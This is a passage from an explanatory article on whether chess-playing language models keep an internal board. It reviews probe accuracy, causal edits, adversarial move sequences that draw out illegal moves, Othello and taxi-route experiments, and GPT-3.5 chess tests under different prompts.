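2. Pick a layer and a square. Multiply the 512 numbers by a table of weights to get 13 scores, one for each thing the square might contain: six kinds of piece for the side to move, six for the opponent, or nothing.
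3. Convert the scores to probabilities and take the most likely content as the reading.
4. Fit the weights on 10,000 games where the true board is known, without changing the model, and test them on 10,000 others.

Each layer needs 64 of these probes, one per square, with separate sets for White's and Black's turns. The networks seem to record whether a piece belongs to the side to move, not whether it is white or black. A probe for piece colour classified only 86% of squares correctly.

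A linear probe only multiplies and adds, so it can't replay the game. If it reads the board accurately, the network must have already computed most of the position from the moves. It is less clear how the network does this. *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei, 2025), a workshop paper, proposes an algorithm that a GPT-2-style model trained on PGN may use.

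The best-known result, from Karvonen's January 2024 blog post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, is that the probes read 99.2% of squares correctly. That figure is for a 16-layer model trained on games by the chess engine Stockfish. The models trained on Lichess games scored 98.0% and 98.6% in the same table. The later paper, which reran some of the experiments, reports 99.1% and 99.6% for the Lichess models. By comparison, the same kind of probe scores about 70% to 75% on a network with random weights. Many squares are easy to guess, since pawns often stay on their starting squares and much of the board is empty.

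### Why 99.2% of squares is not 99.2% of positions

A board has 64 squares, so an error rate of 0.8% per square means about 0.5 wrong squares per position on average. If errors on different squares were independent, the chance of reading the whole board correctly would be 0.992^64, or about 0.6, so about four positions in ten would contain at least one error.

| Model | Squares correct | Average wrong squares per position | Positions with an error, if independent |
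|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess, 8 layers, blog post | 98.0% | 1.28 | 73% |
| Lichess, 16 layers, blog post | 98.6% | 0.90 | 59% |
| Stockfish, 16 layers, blog post | 99.2% | 0.51 | 40% |
| Lichess, 8 layers, paper | 99.1% | 0.58 | 44% |
| Lichess, 16 layers, paper | 99.6% | 0.26 | 23% |

The errors are not independent. A probe that puts a knight on the wrong square will usually also misread the square where the knight really stands. If errors always came in such pairs, 99.2% accuracy would mean a mistake in about 23% of positions. At that accuracy, the share of positions with a mistake could be anywhere from 0.8%, if all the errors were on boards that were entirely wrong, to 51%, if no board had more than one error. Errors are probably also more common in long or messy games.

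Even the lower estimates are hard to reconcile with the model's play. The 16-layer Lichess model made illegal moves only 0.2% of the time, but on the paired assumption the probes would misread about 12% of its positions. Either most of the wrong squares did not affect the move, or the probes misread boards that the model had represented correctly.

### Which board facts a predictor keeps

A network's internal board should contain errors on squares that don't affect its predictions, because training adjusts the network only to predict the next character better. Storing a board fact that never changes the prediction uses capacity that could do something else. The network should therefore keep the facts that help in its training games and store the rest less accurately or not at all. It may also compute the useful facts by shortcuts that work in normal games, such as treating a rook as still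 in its corner unless it appears in the game record. If this argument is right, the internal board could be excellent in common games and poor in strange ones.

Two findings fit this argument. Toshniwal and colleagues found a gap between the piece moved next and other pieces. Karvonen's probes work best at the sixth layer of an eight-layer model and the twelfth of a sixteen-layer model, and their accuracy falls in later layers, as though the network discards board details after using them.

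But the argument predicts errors in the model's representation of the board after a long run of odd moves, when its shortcuts have had more chances to fail. The representation should still be accurate after 1. h3, because the pieces' starting squares are useful in every game.

Models that have to keep every fact about the position also get boards wrong, so usefulness can't be the whole explanation. Walker and Lyons trained such models on 10 million Lichess games and counted an answer as correct only if all 64 squares and 11 other items, such as castling rights and move counters, were right. Scores on new human games had largely levelled off by 18 million parameters. But the designs still scored differently on games of random legal moves, cut to the same lengths, even at the largest size of about 43 million parameters. A network can apparently learn shortcuts suited to human play even when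 its training penalises every wrong square.

There is also evidence that models can apply some board knowledge to situations missing from their training. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* includes a model of 9.7 million parameters trained only on games in which no check ever occurred. The test took the first check in each of 847 new games and compared pairs of quiet moves by pieces other than the king. One move in each pair legally blocked the check, and the other was illegal. The model ranked the legal move higher in 77.2% of pairs, compared with 56.1% for a ranking by move frequency. Games without checks still contain many attacks along lines, and what the model learned from those may have carried over to blocking checks.

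### Whether the model uses the board that probes find

A probe shows that information about the board is present in the network's activations, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. The information could be a by-product of some other calculation, and the network might still choose moves by following patterns common in its training games.

Karvonen's edits test this by changing the internal board and watching the moves. The procedure starts by finding a piece that the model is about to move, such as a pawn on c2. The c2 probe has a set of weights for "my pawn", and subtracting a multiple of them from the activations in several layers erases the pawn from the board that the probes read. The game text stays the same. The model then produces five moves, and a chess program checks them against a board without that pawn. (Karvonen uses similar edits to make the model play better or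 worse.)

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* reports the results for 5,000 positions:

| Model | Legal with the piece removed | Legal on the real board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 40.5% | 99.9% |
| 16 layers, edited | 92.0% | 85.4% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 41.0% | 99.8% |
| 8 layers, edited | 90.4% | 81.8% |

Most of the rise from about 41% occurs because the edited model stops trying to move the missing piece. An edit that only discouraged the model from naming that piece could have the same effect, but then its moves should remain legal on the real board, and many did not. In the 16-layer model, the share of legal moves was 6.6 percentage points higher on the altered board than on the real one, so at least 6.6% of moves were legal only if the piece was gone. A typical example is a queen moving to c2, where the game text still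 has the model's own pawn. Such moves are hard to explain unless the model's choice of move depends on something like the internal board.

The edits only delete pieces that the model was about to move, so they provide little evidence about the squares that it may have wrong. About 8% of moves were still illegal on the altered board, and erasing one pawn also blurred the others. The edits also don't show that the board is the only influence on the move. A habit could still raise the score of Bh5 while the board lowers it.

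In February 2026, however, Balogh and Jelasity reported that in most of the 24 chess models they trained, each with 86 million parameters, the board position read by a probe played no causal role in the next prediction. In one test, they chose legal moves that made the probe's board as wrong as possible. Models trained on random games by ordinary next-token prediction replied with illegal moves less often in this test than when the legal moves were chosen at random.

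The two results may be compatible, because Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer. When Karvonen edited one layer at a time in the 8-layer model, 85.5% of moves fitted the altered board after an edit to the fifth layer, but only 42.5% after an edit to the last, about the same as with no edit. The network has probably already computed its move by the last layer, so changing the board there comes too late to have much effect. The two sets of models also differ in notation and training games, so finding out whether the choice of layer explains the disagreement would require probing and editing the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's models.

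## Move sequences chosen to produce illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity trained these models to test whether an opponent who plays only legal moves can cause a chess network to make an illegal one. Their study is therefore the closest controlled test of why language models make illegal moves after rare openings such as 1. h3.

Balogh and Jelasity test whether a model is sound. Let s be any legal sequence of moves, W(s) the set of moves that are legal after it, and m(s) the move the model gives. The model is sound if m(s) is in W(s) for every s that leaves at least one legal move. It doesn't have to find every legal move or play well. After 1. h3, W(s) contains Black's twenty legal replies. Bh5 isn't one of them, so a model that gave it would be unsound even if it never made another mistake. There are too many sequences to check them all, so they search for counterexamples.

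### How the opponents choose their moves

In each test, a program plays White against the model and makes only legal moves. White succeeds if the model's reply breaks a rule. The five opponents differ in how they choose among White's legal moves:

- The illegal-move search (the "Illegal Move Oracle") tries each move and looks up the probability that the model would then give to every illegal reply. It plays the move after which a single illegal reply gets the highest probability.
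- The board-error search (the "Board State Oracle") plays the move after which a probe reads the board least accurately.
- The detour opponent ("Adversarial Detours") plays the move that the model considers least likely.
- The random opponent picks any legal move.
- The cooperative opponent ("Sequence Model Move") plays the legal move that the model considers most likely. The model in effect plays both sides, with White's illegal moves corrected.

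Suppose one White move would lead the model to assign 30% probability to an illegal bishop move, and another would lead it to assign 5% to an illegal king move. The illegal-move search would play the first. The search needs access to the model's probabilities, which a person typing 1. h3 doesn't use. That person is more like the detour opponent, since 1. h3 is notable only for being unlikely.

The model always plays its most likely move, so most of these opponents would repeat the same game if they started from the same position. To get 1,000 different games, Balogh and Jelasity begin each with a different ten-move opening from the model's training set. They appear to mean ten plies, because they measure game length in plies.

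### Random and curated training games

The 24 models come from six training sets and four training objectives. Three of the sets contain random legal games. The other three are curated: 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase database, 8 million games with the engine Stockfish as White, and the 16 million Lichess games Karvonen used for Chess-GPT.

The first objective is ordinary next-token prediction. The second trains the model to give equal probability to every legal option, and the remaining two add a board probe to each of these, which made little difference. Here are the results for next-token prediction:

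| Training games | Legal moves in unseen games | Random opponent succeeds | Cooperative opponent succeeds | Illegal-move search succeeds (variant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 96.3% | 95.4% | 41.9% | 100.0% |
| Random, 2 million | 99.1% | 85.4% | 40.8% | 99.9% |
| Random, 10 million | 99.9% | 67.3% | 17.2% | 99.4% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 96.4% | 82.3% | 51.3% | 100.0% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 99.8% | 14.9% | 19.0% | 64.4% |
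| Lichess, 16 million | 99.9% | 10.7% | 28.7% | 48.1% |

The variant in the last column adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies instead of considering only the most likely one. The original search succeeded in 97% of games against the model trained on 10 million random games, and in about 39% against the Lichess model. None of the 24 models was sound. A second set of 24 models, built on the newer LLaMA architecture, did somewhat worse. The search succeeded in 98% and 66% of games against the models trained on the same two datasets.

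White succeeds if the model makes an illegal move or writes the end-of-game marker too early. Against the cooperative opponent, the Lichess model wrote the marker too early in 21% of games and made an illegal move in only 3%. About 70% of its training games stop before the rules would end them, mostly because a player resigned, so the model may have learned to resign.

If only illegal moves count, the random opponent succeeded in 9.3% of games against the model trained on 10 million random games and in 4.9% against the Lichess model. The two training sets contain similar numbers of moves, about 1.0 and 1.1 billion. The Lichess model had fewer games with illegal moves because its games were shorter. They lasted 50 plies on average after the opening, compared with 107 for the other model, probably because the Lichess model checkmated the random opponent quickly. Per turn, the two models were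 nearly equal, with about one illegal move in 510 turns for the Lichess model and one in 570 for the random-game model, so these results don't show that human games teach the rules better.

These two kinds of error don't add up to the full success rates. Very long games may explain some of the rest. No training game exceeded 150 plies, and many models became extremely unreliable beyond that length.

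Balogh and Jelasity also sorted the errors by type. If a model answered 1. h3 with g4h5, they would count it as moving a piece that doesn't exist. They would count c8h5 as moving a blocked piece, meaning one with no legal move. For every model, the most common errors included moving a blocked piece and breaking a more complicated rule, such as by jumping over a piece or castling wrongly.

### After random openings

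The Lichess model looked fairly sound in these tests. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this was because it had learned from purposeful play. Such a model puts most of its probability on a few sensible moves, and those moves tend to keep the game close to positions it knows. They tested the idea by replacing the familiar openings with 1,000 random but legal ones that were not in the training set:

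| Opponent | Familiar openings | 10 random moves per player | 20 random moves per player | 30 random moves per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move search | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Detour | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Board-error search | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |
| Cooperative | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |

They conclude that the model had not learned the true rules for how one position leads to another. The results with the cooperative opponent fit their account of familiar play. After ten or twenty random moves per player, the model failed slightly less often than before if both sides then played the model's preferred moves. The random opening did more harm when White kept playing unusual moves.

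The increase may have other causes, such as the greater difficulty of random positions. The familiar openings were also shorter, at about five moves per player, whereas a game that starts with thirty random moves per player has already used 60 of the 150 plies that the model's training covered.

The model trained on random games offers a comparison, because random openings are familiar to it. The illegal-move search still beat this model in 97% of games, more often than it beat the Lichess model after thirty random moves per player. Every other opponent except the cooperative one also beat the random-game model more often. Random positions therefore seem difficult even for a model trained only on them. The comparison is rough, though, because about half of the search's successes against the random-game model were wrong endings, and the published breakdown doesn't cover the Lichess model after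 random openings.

The experiment shows that good results in ordinary games overstate how well a model knows the rules. It doesn't show how much of the increase in illegal moves comes from unfamiliarity and how much from harder positions.

### Variety or number of games

Balogh and Jelasity included random games because earlier work on Othello, a simpler board game, suggested that models learn the rules better from them. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained one network on 20 million random Othello games and another on championship games. They tested each network on new games of the kind it had trained on. The first network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, and the second's was illegal 5.17% of the time.

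One explanation is that the random games contain a wider variety of moves. Good players avoid most legal moves, so a network trained only on their games has little data to distinguish illegal moves from bad ones. The other explanation is that the random set was nearly 180 times as large as the championship network's training set, which had about 112,000 games.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on different amounts of championship and random Othello games. They trained each kind both from scratch and from a version that had already learned ordinary language. With 20,000 games, all fourteen models made fewer errors when the games came from championships. GPT-2 trained from scratch had an error rate of 17.7% with championship games and 26.8% with random ones. Its error rate fell to 5.6% with the full championship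 set of about 120,000 games, but only to 10.4% with 2 million random games. With the full random set, it fell below 0.1%.

This strongly suggests that the number of training games explains the gap Li and colleagues found. But each model was again tested on new games from the same source as its training games, and championship games may be easier to continue legally because they follow common patterns. The results therefore don't show which kind of training leads to fewer illegal moves in unusual positions.

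Detours, which replace some of a network's moves with other legal ones, test that more directly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied them to the two original Othello networks in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. The network trained on random games still produced almost perfect games, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. The two networks were also trained on different numbers of games, which may have contributed to the result.

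Their experiment with taxi routes in Manhattan separates the two explanations better. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions and then replaced one turn in ten at random. The table shows how often each network still gave a valid route:

| Training routes | Number of routes | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 8% |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 31 million | 3% |
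| Random walks | 91 million | at least 99% |

Training a much larger network on ten times as many purposeful routes did not make the directions more robust to detours. Training on three times that number of random routes made them almost unaffected by detours. The variety of the routes probably mattered more than their number in this case.

Chess doesn't follow the same pattern. With about a billion moves in each training set, the detour opponent succeeded in 52% of games against the random-game model but only about 7% against the Lichess model. Lichess games may be varied enough because they come from players of every strength and include many strange openings. The Lichess model's games were also shorter, so it had fewer chances to fail.

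The variety of training positions is easily confused with their number, as in *Generalization or Memorization?*, which compares two versions of a 25-million-parameter chess model on checkmate puzzles. The version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions gave a valid move 98.5% of the time, compared with 28.3% for the version trained on 54,681 positions from engine games. The paper attributes the difference to the kind of positions, but the first version was also trained on 244 times as many, and they were the same kind as the test positions.

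More variety could make a model play worse. Random games contain no information about which moves are good, so training only on them doesn't teach a model to play well. The objective that gives every legal move equal probability has the same drawback, since it trains the model to give a blunder the same probability as a winning move. With Lichess games, this objective cut illegal moves in unseen games from 0.15% to 0.02%. Balogh and Jelasity did not measure playing strength, so the size of any loss is unknown.

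Mixing training sets might avoid much of that trade-off. When *Generalization or Memorization?* added the engine positions to the puzzles, valid moves rose to 99.5% and correct moves from 81.7% to 84.6%. Both changes are small, and the added positions made up only 0.4% of the mixture. A better test would add different amounts of random play to a fixed number of human games, then measure legality and playing strength.

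### Unfamiliar boards without a move list

A model that makes an illegal move after a strange opening may have tracked the pieces incorrectly, or it may be unable to apply the rules to an unusual position. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) removes the first possibility by giving the network the position in FEN. The network has 270 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial language model, and was trained on about 525 million Lichess positions, each paired with Stockfish's preferred move.

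They removed from training every position that is possible only after a pawn promotes, such as one with three white queens. They then tested the network on those positions and on stranger ones, without forcing it to choose a legal move:

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
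| Two bishops on squares of one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks for White | 90.2% | 2.0% |

Legality fell much less than move quality, although the last column partly reflects how many good moves a position offers. The 2026 conference version, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, reaches the same conclusion. Even on the unfamiliar puzzles, the network made only four illegal moves. All four were attempts to move a pinned piece, and 342 positions contained a pinned piece.

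These results can't be compared directly with Balogh and Jelasity's less reassuring ones, because the two studies count errors differently. Mészáros and colleagues check one move per position in this table, while Balogh and Jelasity count a whole game as a failure after a single error. A model with a 3% chance of an illegal move on each of 25 turns would fail in 53% of its games by Balogh and Jelasity's count.

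The shuffled starting positions are the closest to the position after 1. h3, because only pawns and knights can move in them too. The network made a legal pawn move in 851 of the 959 positions and a legal knight move in 74. In the other 34 its move was illegal, although d2d4 was legal in every one. A list of those illegal moves would be useful, because if many were g1f3 with no knight on g1, they would be the same kind of move habit as Bh5 after 1. h3.

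### What this implies for one odd move

The move 1. h3 departs from normal play far less than ten random moves per player do. In the table of random openings, the first ten random moves per player raised the illegal-move search's success rate by about 28 percentage points, an average of 1.4 points per ply. For the random opponent, the average increase was 0.7 points per ply. These figures cover every move the model makes in the rest of the game, so the effect on its next reply should be smaller still. This estimate is crude because the effect may not build up evenly, but it gives no reason to expect that one odd pawn move would often produce an illegal reply.

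The illegal-move search also took many moves to succeed. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, its games lasted about 51 plies after the opening, so White needed about 26 moves, each chosen to cause an error.

These models were also trained on games that start with 1. h3. The Lichess set has roughly 11,000 of them, and the set of 10 million random games should have about 500,000, because White is equally likely to start those with any of the 20 legal moves. The Millionbase set might have only about 35, if 1. h3 is as rare there as in tournament chess. A model trained on Millionbase makes an illegal move about once in 28 turns even in ordinary games, so it seems more likely than the others to play Bh5.

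Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 million random Othello games that never began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on test games was still only 0.02%. Even if just a quarter of those games began with C5 and all the errors occurred in them, the error rate after C5 would be about 0.08%. A network can evidently handle a first move it has never seen, at least in a simpler game and after training on very many games with other first moves.

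None of the chess experiments by Balogh and Jelasity starts at move one, because every game begins with at least ten plies of opening. Testing the first reply would take only twenty prompts per model, one for each first move by White. Comparing the training sets would also help test the habit explanation. In random games, a bishop attacked by a pawn on h3 moves to h5 only by chance, so the sequence "h3 Bh5" should be no more common than chance. A model trained on random games might still answer 1. h3 with an illegal move, but it should have no particular preference for Bh5.

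## GPT-3.5 after strange and random openings

In September 2023, users of the social network X argued about whether OpenAI's models could still play legal chess once a game became strange. The argument began on 18 September, when Slatton (2023) reported that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played at about 1800 Elo and had never attempted an illegal move. Slatton had earlier failed to get GPT-4 to play decent chess, even with long instructions, descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning. The new model was a completion model, which continues a given text, and Slatton prompted it with a PGN record imitating a grandmaster game.

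Other users soon qualified the claim. One had the model play 180 games, 150 of them against Stockfish, and found that 99.7% of its 8,000 moves were legal. Another doubted that the model could handle unfamiliar positions, and tested it by making awkward moves and giving away pieces. It made no illegal moves in that game, although it had made one in the user's previous game, where the play was ordinary.

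Later that month, a post from the account of Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about language models, pointed to an experiment suggesting that GPT models play much worse after random first moves. The post soon disappeared, and another user, Paul Calcraft, published clarifications. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher discussed it with Calcraft and ran further tests. In *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023), he reports that the original experiments were neither conclusive nor reproducible.

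### Acher's games after random moves

Acher wrote a program that played 573 games with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The prompt was a PGN header for an invented world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, followed by the moves so far. He mostly set the temperature to 0, which makes a model give its most likely text instead of choosing randomly among likely options.

In 73 of the games, the program played ten random first moves before the model took over against Stockfish. The model made an illegal move in two of them, or 3%. In 439 ordinary games against Stockfish, Acher counted 70 with an illegal move, or 16%. The random openings seem to have made the model more reliable, but this is misleading because he counted any output that was not a legal move. Sorting the outputs by type gives a different picture:

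| Output | Stockfish, ordinary opening (439 games) | Stockfish, random opening (73 games) | Random opponent (61 games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1-0" or "1-" | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn promotion without the new piece, such as "gxh8=" | 6 | 0 | 13 |
| Start of a comment, such as "{The" | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Move that the rules forbid | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 70 | 2 | 16 |

Most of the 70 errors were the text "1-0", which records a win for White. In all but one of those games, the model had Black. Acher checked the 48 games with Stockfish and found that White had a forced checkmate in 19 and a large advantage in 25, so the model may in effect have been resigning. His header probably encouraged this, because its line "Result 1-0" marked the game as a loss for Black, and human players often resign lost positions.

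If only moves that the rules forbid are counted as errors, GPT-3.5 made errors in 1.4% of games after ordinary openings and 2.7% after random ones. The eight errors, two of them in the 73 games with random openings, are too few to show that random openings did any harm. If the type of opening made no difference, at least two of the eight errors would still fall in those 73 games about a third of the time. The true rate after random openings could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 9.5%.

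The model's errors against Stockfish look much rarer when counted by move. Acher counted 0.3% of its 23,066 moves in the ordinary games as illegal, or 0.09% without the "1-0" outputs. The six moves that broke the rules of chess were about one in 3,800 of the total.

Acher examined eight illegal moves by hand, apparently the six from ordinary games and the two from random openings. Three moved a pinned piece, three jumped over another piece, one captured the model's own pawn and one went to a square the piece could not reach. Most of these errors concern how pieces affect one another, so they are less crude than a bishop move to h5 after 1. h3 would be.

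The games against a random opponent are closer to the case of 1. h3, because a random opponent with White can start with any legal move. Acher doesn't say how many of these games the model played as Black, but in one it answered 1. g4 with e5 and, after 2. f4, gave checkmate with Qh4#. All 16 of the model's errors in these games were incomplete promotions or comments. Of the other 45 games, it won 44 and drew one.

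These results show that a strange opening need not cause illegal moves, at least for this model with a PGN prompt, but they don't rule out that some strange openings do. Acher's later post, *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess*, reports that a simple sequence of four moves led both models to make an illegal move, as it had with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several others. A test with random openings can easily miss such a sequence. Random openings also change both the order of the moves and the position on the board, which Carlini separated in experiments on the same GPT-3.5 model.

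Short games may also have helped the model. Acher found that random first moves quickly gave one side a clear advantage, so he didn't use those games to estimate the model's strength. One-sided games tend to be short, but he doesn't report how long these lasted.

### Header and temperature

Some users on X thought the names of famous players in the header made the model play well. In 99 of the ordinary games, Acher used mixed-up names, such as "MVL, Magnus", and lower ratings. The model's estimated strength hardly changed, and 19% of those games contained an error by his broad count, compared with 15% of the others. He concluded that no special header made the model play well, but that a PGN header was a good way to start.

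Temperature seems to have mattered more than Acher suggests. He calls the increase in errors at a temperature of 0.8 slight, but his figures imply errors in about 29% of games at that setting and 12% at 0. The mix of colours may explain part of the gap, since 59 of the 70 errors occurred when the model had Black. The model also played worse at 0.8, where its estimated Elo was 1519, compared with 1742 at 0.

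### The chat models

Acher also tested two chat models, which OpenAI had trained further to hold conversations. When he gave them the PGN prompt, they tended to explain instead of moving, so he told them to act as a grandmaster and sent the moves as separate messages. He gave the older completion model text-davinci-003 the same kind of PGN prompt as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

| Model | Type | Games against Stockfish with an error | Games against a random opponent with an error |
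|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Completion | 70 of 439 (16%) | 16 of 61 (26%) |
| GPT-4 | Chat | 30 of 94 (32%) | 26 of 85 (31%) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Chat | 28 of 30 (93%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |

These totals greatly understate the gap between the first two models. Nearly all of GPT-4's 30 errors against Stockfish were real moves that the rules forbade, such as Bxf6 or Kxf3. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct made six such errors in 439 games. Acher also automatically repaired incomplete promotions for GPT-4, but not for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

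He didn't test the chat models after random openings because they already failed so often in ordinary games. GPT-3.5-turbo made illegal moves in almost every game, so if it had answered 1. h3 with Bh5, the rare opening would have been only one possible cause.

Acher calls his results the first solid evidence that training for chat makes GPT worse at chess. But the chat models also received a different prompt, and OpenAI may have trained them on different chess games. The completion format is also not enough by itself to ensure legal play. Text-davinci-003, a completion model, made an illegal move in 72 of 73 games, and its longest game lasted only 20 moves.

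### The same model with the full record

Comparing one model under two prompts gives better evidence about the effect of format. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, first written before GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct came out, makes this comparison with the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. In one set of games, the author told the model to act as a grandmaster and reply only with a move, then gave it the full record of the game before each of its turns. In the other, the author chatted with it normally.

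The author deliberately played a bizarre opening against ChatGPT that began 1. e4 f5 2. Nh3 fxe4 3. Nf4 Nf6 4. b4 e5 5. b5. Given the full record, ChatGPT played legally throughout and gave checkmate on move 19. In ordinary conversation, after another unconventional opening, it could not produce a legal move by move 8. Against the weakest level of Stockfish, it won in 22 moves with the full record, but in conversation it could not find a legal move by move 14.

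The 19-move game is good evidence that ChatGPT doesn't play from move habits alone. If habits gave a legal move 80% of the time in such odd positions, a run of 19 legal moves would happen only about once in 70 games. But the author goes too far in treating the game as proof that ChatGPT fully understands the rules. With the same prompt, ChatGPT tried to move a rook through its own pawn on move 20 of a game against a stronger level of Stockfish, and trying again didn't help.

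The comparison covers only six games, and the prompts differed in more than the game record. One assigned a role and forbade commentary, while the other allowed chat. The author guesses that the record made the difference because it looked more like the games in the training data. GPT-4 depended less on the prompt. It checkmated the author in 22 moves with the full record and in 24 during ordinary conversation.

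More information about the board did not necessarily help. A commenter had GPT-3.5 keep track of the position in FEN. From the start, the model struggled to write a correct FEN. It made its first illegal move on move 7 and was making many by about move 13. The commenter attributed this to the model having seen few FENs in training.

The comments also include a game in which GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct responded to a strange opening with terrible but legal moves. The user, playing White, moved the king to h3 step by step, and the model continued the pattern by copying each step with its own king until both kings were on the h-file. The user gave checkmate on move 9.

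### Examples and repeated moves

The blogger Dynomight returned to the puzzle in November 2024, first playing a range of language models against Stockfish. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that the one surprise was GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which could compete with Stockfish on its lower settings.

A second round of experiments aimed to improve how OpenAI's newer chat models played chess. According to Willison, the two prompt changes that helped most were including three examples, each with a list of moves and a valid reply, and having the model write out all the previous moves before adding its own. With careful prompting, GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024, played almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

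Three examples can show a model what kind of answer to give but can't teach it chess, so GPT-4o must already have had most of the ability that the better prompt revealed.

Repeating the moves probably works by restoring the kind of text that the model learned to continue. In a chat, the software inserts markers and often instructions between the game record and the model's reply. Once the model has written out "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", Black's second move comes next, as in a PGN file. To answer 1. h3, the model would first write "1. h3" and then its reply. This might prevent errors caused by the chat format, but it would not remove any tendency to write Bh5 after h3, and could even strengthen it by putting the two moves side by side.

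Dynomight's experiments measured how well the models played and partly hid their illegal moves. If one of OpenAI's models failed to give a legal move in ten attempts, the program chose a legal move at random. The better results therefore don't show how much the new prompts reduced illegal moves.

*When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) measured how often GPT-3.5-turbo gave an illegal move when asked for the next move at a random point in each of about 6,800 games. Among prompts that almost always produced a readable move, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25%. When GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct continued a PGN, about 0.1% of its moves as White and 0.25% as Black were illegal.

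Examples made GPT-3.5-turbo much worse in that study. The prompt said that outputs should look like "Bb3", "O-O" or "aRxd3#", the last of which isn't correct SAN. These were moves without positions, whereas Dynomight's examples paired a game with a suitable reply. A short reminder of the task at the end of the prompt greatly improved the results.

For each prompt, the study then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-3.5-turbo on good chess moves. After this training, the copies that received the game as one continuous record made fewer illegal moves than those that received it as alternating messages, but no copy became as reliable as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The post was originally titled *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, which is a more general claim. A commenter objected that more training might have closed the gap and that the result might apply only to GPT-3.5 and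 chess.

Format also matters for later models. Kolasani and colleagues tested more than 50 models in 2025 and found that performance varied widely with how they presented the game.

### Reciting the rules and following them

A model may also be able to state the rules without applying them. In *Large Language Models on the Chessboard*, Kuo, Hsueh and Tsai (2023) had the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo play Black in 1,000 games against Stockfish. They prompted it to act as a rival player and exchange moves one message at a time. If it gave an illegal move, the program prompted it again, ending the game after ten illegal moves in a row.

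The model made at least one illegal attempt on 26% of its moves, and did not win a game. Yet when Kuo and colleagues asked about the rules, it recited all of them correctly several times. They then varied the prompt, playing 400 games with each version:

| Change to the prompt | Moves with an illegal attempt | Average game length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 18.8 |
| "Please do not make illegal moves" | 27% | 18.1 |
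| Summary of the rules | 33% | 13.2 |
| All previous moves repeated | 31% | 24.0 |
| List of its illegal attempts on that turn | 23% | 13.0 |
| Step-by-step analysis before each move | 37% | 18.5 |
| Description of the board in English | 47% | 19.3 |

Asking the model to avoid illegal moves had no useful effect, and reminding it of the rules made things worse. Kuo and colleagues suggest that the summary of the rules drew the model's attention away from the moves. The English description listed where every piece was and what it could capture, but it led to the most illegal attempts. The researchers think the model's chess ability depended on being given the game in SAN, the notation in which it had probably seen most games.

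When the moves were repeated, games lasted longer and the model needed fewer attempts to correct an error, but it made errors on more of its moves. One reason may be that errors became more common as games went on, so longer games included more of the difficult moves. The method also differed from Dynomight's. Kuo and colleagues put the record of moves in the user's message, whereas Dynomight had the model write it out immediately before its own move.

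*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* also put the game record in the user's message, and ChatGPT played much better there. But the post reports only four such games with GPT-3.5, too few to estimate reliably how often the prompt works. The two prompts were also worded differently, and Kuo and colleagues sampled moves at a temperature of 1, which makes unlikely moves more probable than a lower temperature would.

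Kuo and colleagues deliberately excluded rare openings. Stockfish always started with e4, d4, Nf3 or e3, so the study can't show whether an unusual first move would have made illegal replies more common. Even after these familiar openings, games often ended at the model's second or third move, after ten illegal attempts in a row.

### Fischer Random chess

On 19 September 2023, a user on X who had just confirmed that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct could play full legal games tried it on Fischer Random chess (also called Chess960), a variant with shuffled starting positions. The model suggested an illegal move on move 2. The user got the same result a few times with different starting positions, but didn't publish the prompts or the moves.

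The failure is hard to interpret without the prompts. The moves in a PGN don't show where the pieces began, so a Fischer Random record normally includes the starting position as a FEN in its header. If the user left out the FEN, the model had no information about the changed starting position. If the user included it, the model may have failed to use it and predicted moves as if the pieces began on their usual squares, which would have worked for almost every game in its training data.

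A habitual first move such as e5 is still legal in Fischer Random, but a habitual knight move on move 2 may not be, because the knight may have started on a different square. After 1. h3, the pieces are still on their usual squares, so a model that relied on the standard setup would place them correctly.

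## The same position reached by different moves

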